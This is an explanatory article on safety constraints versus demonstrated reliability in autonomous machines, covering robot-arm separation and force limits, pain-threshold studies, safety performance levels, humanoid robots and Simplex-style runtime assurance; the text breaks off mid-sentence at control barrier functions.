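# Built-in safety limits and demonstrated reliability as reasons to trust autonomous systems

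## What counts as a reason to trust an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars and pilotless aircraft, many of which are heavy or fast enough to kill. Designers and regulators give two broad kinds of reason for relying on such a machine. The first is a safety constraint, which is a limit built into the system that blocks a class of harmful action even if the main software commands it. The second is demonstrated reliability, meaning proofs, tests or a record of use that show the machine fails rarely enough for the job.

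The International Federation of Robotics, in *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, describes a mobile robot in a Swiss factory that stops when an employee comes over to inspect its progress and starts again when the employee walks away. If a similar robot carried goods along a warehouse aisle, a worker picking stock there might ask the site engineer why it will not hit her. The engineer might say that a laser scanner caps the robot's speed whenever a person is near, and that the navigation software cannot lift the cap. He might say that a mathematician has proved that the robot's stopping rule always leaves room to brake. He might point to thousands of test runs at a dummy without a collision, or to a fleet of identical robots that has run for two million hours without injuring anyone.

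The speed cap is a safety constraint. If it holds, the worker's protection from hard impacts does not depend on how good the navigation software is. The test runs and fleet hours are demonstrated reliability, which shows how the robot has behaved but not why. The proof is harder to classify because the stopping rule is a constraint, and the proof demonstrates something about that rule.

### Safety, reliability and some neighbouring terms

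A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as an injury. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on automatic safety back-ups, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. A failure, by contrast, occurs when a part or the whole system stops doing what its specification requires, such as when a scanner stops detecting objects or a brake sticks.

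Hobbs and colleagues define reliability as freedom from errors and failures, and safety as freedom from harm. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates the difference with a gun that is both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but just as reliable and no longer safe in a crowded mall. A warehouse robot can also be reliable but unsafe. If its scanner sweeps at shin height and a worker is leaning out from a shelf above the beam, the robot can drive into her even though every component meets its specification. Conversely, a robot that breaks down every morning and won't move is unreliable but harms nobody.

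Leveson writes that in virtually every accident she has examined, someone had earlier produced a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the accident could not or would not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how many systems had similar assessments and never hurt anyone. She is more persuasive about why such assessments fail. They usually add up random hardware failures, assume that the failures are independent, and leave out accidents in which no part failed. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to figures that engineers calculate from component failures. It has less force against a count of injuries or dangerous failures for the complete system where it actually operates, because such a count already measures something close to safety.

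Verification and validation differ in a similar way. Hobbs and colleagues write that verification answers the question "Did we build the system right?" and validation answers "Did we build the right system?" If the requirement says the warehouse robot must brake whenever the scanner reports an object within three metres, an engineer verifies the robot by checking that it does. To validate it, the engineer has to find out whether three metres is enough in an aisle where people step out from behind racks. Leveson thinks most of the danger lies in getting the requirements wrong. She has seen hundreds of software-related accidents and found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one investigator's experience, although a long one, and it is a reason not to assume that a machine is safe because its code has no errors.

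The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds, places or tasks for which people have designed and approved a system. For the robot, it might be dry indoor floors, marked aisles and trained staff. A safe state is a condition in which engineers assume that the system does no harm. For a ground robot this usually means standing still, but that assumption fails if the robot halts while pressing someone against a rack. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that fall back on a safe circling pattern, or on a safe orbit for spacecraft.

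### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A worker may feel at ease beside a dangerous robot or frightened of a harmless one. Researchers often start from Lee and See's definition of trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) adopts this definition. More trust is an improvement only if the machine deserves it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) links trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness to over-reliance, and trust that falls short of it to disuse. Trust that matches the system's trustworthiness is called "calibrated".

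Survey results show how easily people's trust in a system can change without much evidence about whether it is trustworthy. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. About a quarter said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The share was nearly 72% among people who had already ridden in one and 21% among those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to book a ride. But even if the ride itself changed someone's mind, one uneventful trip is almost no evidence about crashes that happen once in many thousands of trips.

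Good evidence can also mislead. The encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. A person can have either without the other. Tests, proofs and records can justify trust in a machine that may still turn out to be dangerous.

Many philosophers would not use the word "trust" for a robot. People rely on alarm clocks, but a clock that breaks disappoints its owner without betraying her. On this view, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them, at least past a certain point, so a speed cap would replace trust rather than earn it. Engineers generally use the word in a plainer sense. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation on general-purpose robots, Quartey (2026) asks whether people have the means to judge if continued reliance on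 a robot's decisions is warranted. The philosophers' point still applies in this sense, because a speed cap shifts the worker's reliance from the navigation software to the cap.

### Why each ground leans on the other

That reliance can go wrong. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces a US workplace-safety record of an accident on 24 May 2019. A worker was labeling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that moves loads around a plant. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone changed the program to mark it as free. The vehicle then set down a pallet of tile there, pinning her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The woman went to hospital with a dislocated and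 fractured hip.

Two safety constraints were meant to protect the worker from the vehicle. One was a setting that somebody could edit. The other had a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective function does not work when a person or a sensor triggers it. One accident is not enough to estimate that chance. To learn how often an emergency stop fails, an operator has to press it many times or collect records from many vehicles, which is the same kind of evidence used to demonstrate reliability. The international standard for driverless trucks, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), reflects this need for evidence in its subtitle, which pairs "safety requirements" with "verification".

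Demonstrated reliability also depends on built-in limits, because a reliability figure nearly always describes a system that has them. The common arrangement is runtime assurance. A simple safety monitor watches a complex main controller, often learned from data, and when trouble is close it hands control to a backup controller, which may do no more than brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar design for a driverless car, with a main channel that plans the driving, a checker that can reject the plan, and a fallback that brings the car to a condition of minimal risk. If a fleet of these cars drives a million miles without a crash, that record is evidence about all three parts working together. Nobody can tell from the total how often the checker stopped something dangerous that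 the main channel proposed, so the record would no longer apply if the company removed the checker.

Hobbs and colleagues favour runtime assurance, but they write that a monitor should add to confidence in safety, not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. They also list its drawbacks, including extra hardware and software that can fail and a larger attack surface. They advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job or where engineers can check the main controller exhaustively. An assessor who counts both a simple safety channel and a record of operation can partly calculate how much confidence the two give together.

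### Three questions to ask of any evidence

Most real arguments combine built-in safety limits with demonstrated reliability, so the worker learns little from which label a piece of evidence carries. She would learn more by asking which harm the evidence covers, what assumptions it depends on, and whether it still holds after a software update or in a new place of use.

Many impressive figures do not show that a system will avoid causing harm. A speed cap limits how hard a robot can strike someone but does not stop a badly stacked load from toppling. Success rates have the same weakness. In Quartey's example, a person asks a robot to carry a book to the sofa while keeping out of a certain part of the room. A record of successful deliveries would not show whether the robot stayed out of that area. Likewise, the warehouse fleet might deliver nearly every pallet on time while passing within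 a hand's breadth of people all day.

Salako and Muhammad show that a single error count can hide how many dangers a system missed. They imagine a log of 50,000 decisions by a driverless car's safety monitor, of which 49,996 were correct. Of the four errors, two were false alarms, where the monitor stepped in needlessly, and two were missed dangers. The overall error rate is 8 in 100,000, and the rate of missed dangers is 4 in 100,000. If the log had recorded only "four errors", the number of missed dangers could have been anything from none to four. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail.

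Assumptions are easiest to see in a proof. Ignoring any delay in sensing, a robot moving at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres. If dust on the floor halves the grip, it needs 4 metres. A proof that used the figure for a clean floor is still mathematically correct, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time on the dusty floor. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for a range of floors in advance, but this makes the robot slower or more cautious.

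Statistical evidence also rests on assumptions, which people notice less often. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that the monitor's decisions are independent of one another and made under unchanging conditions, which they concede is approximate at best. The warehouse fleet's two million hours would be much weaker grounds for trust if the robots had spent most of them in empty aisles at night.

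Built-in safety limits and demonstrated reliability differ most clearly when the software changes. If a safety monitor works regardless of how the main controller reaches its decisions, the monitor's verification still holds when the controller is updated. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the chief advantages of runtime assurance, given how often developers now want to update complex software. A record of use, however, strictly applies only to the version that was used and the conditions it was used in. As an example of suitably narrow conditions, Salako and Muhammad give city driving on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, between 10 and 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. They treat the same junction at a different speed as a separate case. Statisticians have begun to work out how much of an old record can count towards a new version, but their methods need some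 further argument, for instance that the change was an improvement.

Constraints can also stop working, usually because their surroundings change. The tile plant's excluded area protected people until somebody edited it. Leveson gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, and the rocket exploded. For reasons like these, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that any claim about a robot identify the system and model versions and the operating domain, and that the evidence for the claim specify which changes require new validation. It places such claims inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

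### Controllers that nobody wrote line by line

All of this applies to ordinary software, but it is more pressing for learned controllers. In a conventional robot, a programmer writes the rule that slows the machine near people, and a reviewer can read it. Training a neural network instead adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples or earn a high score. The resulting controller may dependably slow the robot near people, but a reviewer has no written rule or design to compare with the requirement, and often the requirement itself exists only as a collection of examples.

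Reading the code was not enough to establish whether earlier systems could be trusted. Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for a single aircraft collision-avoidance system, far more than anyone could test. But reviewers could reason about the design piece by piece. Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the complexity of neural controllers often ruled out rigorous guarantees, despite some notable efforts to provide them. In October 2026, Quartey still describes learned policies as giving weak guarantees about what will happen and why.

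Developers can respond by constraining the learned part from outside, by building up a long enough record of its behaviour, or by doing some of each. In the warehouse, the outside constraint may be the cleaner solution, since a laser scanner measures the distance to an obstacle without having to recognise it as a person. On a public road, it is harder to keep the constraint separate from the learned part. The safety monitor in Salako and Muhammad's car works from the tracks of nearby objects, and in a modern vehicle a neural network may well have produced those tracks. If the network misses a cyclist, the monitor may have no track of the cyclist to react to.

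## Fixed limits on force, speed and distance in robots that work near people

Robot arms in factories largely avoid the problem of the missed cyclist. Their safety limits depend on things that fairly simple devices can measure, such as the distance to the nearest person and the arm's speed and force. Engineers can set these limits as numbers before anyone switches the robot on. Most of the numbers come from two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publications. ISO 10218 is the general safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the arm's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that fits the arm with a tool and installs it in a workplace. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, added rules for arms that share a space with workers.

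ISO replaced both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new editions incorporate ISO/TS 15066. They also drop the term "collaborative robot", and IDEC, a maker of control equipment, explains that the standard now refers to collaborative applications instead. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver, so an assessor has to judge the whole installation.

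The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration under the new edition. In hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm by holding it. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting lets the arm touch people, but only gently.

### Stopping in time

A protective stop is a halt that a safety device triggers automatically, for instance when a worker crosses a light beam. An emergency stop is triggered by a person pressing a button. Engineers also classify stops by how they handle power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, and the brakes clamp the joints. In a category 1 stop, the controller slows the robot under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop halts the robot but keeps the motors powered while a monitor checks that nothing moves. For an arm bolted to the floor, all of these normally end in a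 safe state, unless the arm has already trapped somebody.

If the robot stopped whenever anyone entered the room, it would get little done. Speed and separation monitoring lets it keep working until the nearest person comes within the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

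Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is the system's reaction time, and *t*ₛ is the robot's stopping time. *B* is the robot's stopping distance. *C*, the intrusion allowance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z* is the combined uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the engineer assumes a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second.

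Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during the reaction time | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | steady braking over 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | set by the sensor | 0.20 m |
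| Sensor and robot position uncertainties | added together | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | | **1.19 m** |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement, so a slower stop greatly increases the distance needed. If a heavier load doubled the braking time to 0.6 seconds, the distance would grow to 1.82 metres. The calculation also assumes a walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, 0.56 metres more than the calculation allows, and could reach the arm while it is still moving.

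Published examples give shorter distances for small, quick arms. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for the small UR3 arm at half a metre per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensing systems, gives only 0.236 metres for the larger UR10e, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The survey assumes a speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. These values are inconsistent, because an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in that time travels 0.25 metres. Using that distance raises the total to about 0.44 metres. An integrator therefore needs stopping times and distances from the actual arm, carrying its tool and its heaviest load.

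An integrator can also solve the formula for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. The arm then slows gradually as a person approaches, instead of running at full speed until the person is within a set distance and then stopping.

### Touching without injuring

For power and force limiting, the engineer starts from the largest force that a given part of the body may receive and works back to a speed. The calculation treats the body part as a spring that the robot compresses. If *F* is the force limit and *k* the stiffness of the spring, the highest permitted speed is:

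*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

*m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that each brings to the collision. For example, an arm might have an effective mass of 10 kilograms, and a chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. With a force limit of 110 newtons, roughly the weight of an 11-kilogram object, the arm may move at about 0.25 metres per second. If it picks up another 10 kilograms, the speed limit drops to about 0.19 metres per second. People walk more than six times that fast, which is why factories often find force-limited robots slow.

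The formula describes a blow to a body part that is free to move away. If a hand is caught between the gripper and a table, the force can keep building after the first contact. ISO/TS 15066 therefore distinguishes impacts from pinching, and the robot needs a limit on its sustained force as well as its speed.

### The volunteers behind the force limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the onset of pain. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that accurate data on mild injury did not exist, and that experiments to collect them raise ethical problems. Pain starts at a lower load than injury, so a limit based on pain should leave a margin before injury.

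Some of the figures came from a University of Mainz study reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). About 100 volunteers took part, and the researchers tested 29 points on the body, but only for slow pinching by a small, fairly hard object. The limits for impacts and blunt contact were provisional estimates from the literature.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, set out to replace those estimates. They tested 112 volunteers of working age at 28 points, from the forehead to the calf. Not every volunteer took every test, and none was injured. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a contact piece into the body at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch to report slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck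 the volunteer repeatedly, 0.05 metres per second faster each time (0.01 on the head), until the volunteer said "stop". The contact piece was either an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges or a foam disc 30 millimetres across. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

Behrens and colleagues propose limits for blunt pinching of 40 newtons at the jaw muscle, 80 at the breastbone and 150 at the back of the hand. Their limits for blunt impacts are higher, at 70, 110 and 250 newtons.

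Robots that stay within these proposed limits could still cause pain. Each limit is the 75th percentile of pain thresholds in a workforce that is 70% male, so three-quarters of the group would already have felt pain at that load. On the forehead, the average volunteer reported pain from blunt pinching at 77 newtons, and the proposed limit is 110. Women also had lower thresholds at many points. With the study's fitted parameters, the 75th percentile for pinching at the breastbone would be about 50 newtons in an all-female workforce, against 80 for the mixed one. ISO/TS 15066 uses the same percentile for its Mainz-based limits, so a robot that hits a worker at the limit will probably cause some pain. The limits are easier to justify as protection against injury, which seems to need about three times as much force, but when Behrens and colleagues wrote, only one pilot study had examined the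 onset of injury in more than one person.

Laboratories also disagree about the thresholds. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz pinching test on a control group of eleven people and found that the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as those they measured. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 in the control group. The Mainz researchers had also reported a force threshold of only 36 newtons for the abdomen, which is hard to reconcile with such a high pressure on soft tissue. The control group was small, but the discrepancy is a reason to suspect that some of the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are too high.

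Park and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body and got results much closer to the control group's. Their average thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre over a nerve in the arm to 196 on the back of the hand. But they told volunteers to stop at 4 to 5 on a ten-point pain scale, a level they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, whereas Behrens and colleagues measured the first slight pain.

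The shape of the robot also matters. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed three aluminium blocks against the arms of eleven men. Just above the elbow, the men reported pain at an average of 20 newtons with a 7-millimetre block, 64 with a 14-millimetre block and 32 with a 24-millimetre block. The sample is small, and Lucas and colleagues do not know why the middle size needed the most force to cause pain. The Mainz, Korean and Magdeburg researchers had all used the 14-millimetre size, so limits from their tests may be too high for parts of other sizes. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, an impact study with 37 volunteers, also found that results varied considerably with the conditions of contact.

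The experiments did not cover everyone or every part of the body. Behrens and colleagues accepted only healthy people between 16 and 67, and their physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow might damage nearby nerves. The team estimated the limit for that muscle by multiplying the value for the temple by 1.2. Their list of points does not include the eyes or the throat. Park and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues, and Han, Park and colleagues (2022, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*) tested only men. Sensitivity can change over a few centimetres of skin, so Behrens and colleagues treat their limits as valid only for the tested points, not for whole regions of the body. The limits are still useful, but they are less exact than a figure in newtons suggests.

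### How often the limit itself may fail

A limit protects the worker only while the equipment that enforces it works. In the separation example, a scanner must detect her, a safety controller must compare her distance with 1.19 metres, and the brakes must engage. Standards therefore set a permitted failure rate for each of these safety functions. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls, grades functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SILs) for the same purpose.

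| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 normally required level d and a design in which no single fault could disable the safety function. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, Class I covers very weak robots, which usually need only level b. All others are in Class II and must meet the usual higher requirements. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the new edition also specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot.

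If a thousand robots each work 4,000 hours a year, level d allows between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures a year across the fleet for each safety function, while level b allows between 12 and 40. Most such failures would not injure anyone, since a person also has to be in the way.

To reach level d, engineers usually build two channels. Each has a processor that reads its own sensor signals and can cut power to the motors through its own switch, and the robot stops if the processors' results differ. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a daily test finds any fault, and the failures are independent, both channels will be down together about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If 2% of failures disable both at once, perhaps through a power surge or a mistake in shared software, the rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly eighty times higher. Shared failures then account for almost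 all of the rate, and they are the hardest to estimate.

Engineers mostly calculate these rates from component data, so Leveson's objection to adding up hardware failures applies to them. A good performance level is evidence that the robot will stop when somebody comes within 1.19 metres, but it isn't evidence that this distance is enough.

### Tools and loads that are dangerous at any speed

Power and force limiting works for blunt objects. A needle, a blade or the raw edge of a metal sheet can cut skin at a few newtons, and a hot soldering iron can burn it with hardly any force. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but the job may require a sharp tool. The integrator then has to cover the tool, put up a fence or keep the robot away from people by monitoring distance.

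Keeping people out of the arm's reach may not protect them, because a load that slips from a fast-moving gripper can fly further than the arm can reach. Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) excludes loads of molten metal, acid and radiating material, as well as places open to the public.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Two-legged robots are harder to make safe because they need power to stay upright. A category 0 stop, the simplest way to make a fixed arm safe, can make them fall over. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone 1.7 metres away, well beyond the separation distance in the example above.

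Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed the safety systems of Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication with it failed, which created a new hazard. Agility next added a dedicated onboard safety computer to intervene when the main controller made a bad decision, and gave Digit a category 1 stop. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling. It therefore depends on working legs, sensors and balance software, and a fault in any of these might be the reason for stopping. Agility decided that these measures were not enough and kept the robots behind physical barriers.

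Existing standards do not cover balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving about, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the one for service robots excludes industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to keep their balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". The text was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by mid-2026. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that it still had no publication date, although the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A separate Part 2, on installing these robots in a workplace, is planned. In China, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards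 for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline with a target date of 2028.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot intended to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling may be the nearest thing a humanoid has to a safe state, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall. But each extra second it takes to kneel adds 1.6 metres to the separation distance, to allow for a person walking towards it.

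Digit 5 also relies on AI to detect people, so it could miss a person, as in the case of the missed cyclist. Agility accepts that it must measure how often the AI fails and keep monitoring it in use. General sale is due only in late 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026). Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but the earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of what the new robot will do when somebody walks up to it.

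## Safety envelopes that come with a proof

A fixed separation distance works for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a driverless car needs a limit that changes with its speed, because a gap that is generous at walking pace is far too short at motorway speed. Engineers call such a limit a safety envelope, meaning the set of states, such as combinations of speed and distance, in which a machine can still avoid harm and is meant to stay. With a good mathematical model of how the machine moves, they can sometimes prove that it will never leave the envelope, whatever its main controller does.

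The proofs are usually short, and few people dispute the mathematics. Most disagreement is about the numbers used in them, such as how hard a car can brake, and about whether the sensors supply what the proofs require.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, and much of runtime assurance still follows it. The backup controller continuously computes its own command so the safety monitor can switch to it at any moment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating a learned controller's capability from its authority. The learned controller can output any command, but its commands take effect only while the monitor allows them.

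The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a warehouse robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared is driving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 2.2 metres away. It needs 2 metres to stop. The main controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second. A monitor that checks only for a collision during that time would allow the command. But the robot would then be 1.995 metres from the wall, moving at 2.1 metres per second, and would need 2.205 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 0.65 metres per second.

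A Simplex monitor instead checks whether the backup could still save the robot after the robot had carried out the command for one step. In this example it couldn't, so the backup takes over immediately and the robot stops 0.2 metres from the wall. The safety proof works by induction. The robot starts in a state from which the backup can recover. Each later step either leads to another such state or puts the backup in charge, which then keeps the robot safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues call the recoverable states the safe set, and it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

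For a robot facing a wall, the safe set has a simple formula. The speed must be no more than √(2*ad*), where *d* is the distance to the wall and *a* is the braking deceleration. Engineers can work this out in advance, which leaves the monitor very little to compute. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for a machine with many interacting variables, the calculation may be impossible, or may give a set much smaller than the true one, so that the backup takes over needlessly. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. This adapts better to changing surroundings, but it needs a fast onboard computer, and the forecasts get less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

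*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two methods. Engineers work out beforehand how each backup controller behaves, and the monitor uses the results to build a safe set that fits the current conditions. The system has several backups because one may recover from a state where another can't. In three test runs, the system stayed within its limit of 1 metre of sideways deviation, and a backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. Three runs show that the method can work, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of how often it would fail.

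A backup also has to cope with wind, slippery floors and errors in the model. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proves a result about recovery under such disturbances for robots working near their performance limits. Suppose that, without any disturbance, the backup would steer a robot back towards its planned path at a rate of half the remaining distance per second. At 0.4 metres off the path, the robot would move back at 0.2 metres per second, so a disturbance pushing it outwards at up to that speed can't take it beyond 0.4 metres. A steady push of 0.1 metres per second leaves it no more than 0.2 metres off in the long run. If the push reaches 0.3 metres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only the recovery, so the main controller can take any action provided that the switch to the backup happens while the robot is still within 0.4 metres of the path.

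Some machines must also recover quickly. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions, one inside the other. The main controller operates the machine in the inner region. If the machine leaves that region, a backup must return it by a set deadline without letting it leave the outer one. The method applies to systems with linear equations of motion, which makes the proof easier but excludes many real machines unless a linear approximation is good enough.

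### Backups that nobody has verified

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct way to do this when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Its variant doesn't require the advance proof and instead checks the backup's plans while the machine is running.

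At each step the main controller proposes one command. The backup, which may be an unverified neural network, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe throughout and could then safely repeat the last command forever, as a parked car can. If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the machine continues with the sequence stored earlier, which has already passed the check.

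The machine stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, provided it starts with a safe sequence, the monitor is correct and the model of the machine is accurate. This guarantee would also hold for a useless monitor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if it always issues commands from which recovery is possible, the backup always finds a safe sequence when there is one, and the monitor never rejects a safe sequence.

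The researchers tested the design on simulated robots that started evenly spaced around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, and the researchers could make them unsafe by cutting the optimisation short. With seven robots, at the eleventh step, the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan took all the robots out of the circle safely. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

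The other case study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft. The backup was a set of neural networks that compressed the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for pilotless aircraft. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Analysts had mostly studied the system with two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups, all flying towards the centre of a circle, and set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet.

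| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours, while the monitor let them fly close to their direct routes. With fifteen, the aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

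The margin of half a foot in the last row exists only because the simulation left out wind and sensor error. In the robot study, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for such errors by calculating the whole region that each robot might occupy. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple equations of motion. Aircraft need more computation. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but less than four times faster for fifteen on a single processor. At that speed, simulating a 30-second manoeuvre for fifteen aircraft would take about eight seconds, which is too long for a system that chooses a new command every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans, but the system could rarely use the main controller's commands until someone wrote faster code.

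### Adjusting commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex system intervenes abruptly. Passengers may feel the brakes come on at full force, and control can flip back and forth between the two controllers. Control barrier functions allow a smoother intervention. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The machine may then use only commands that satisfy:

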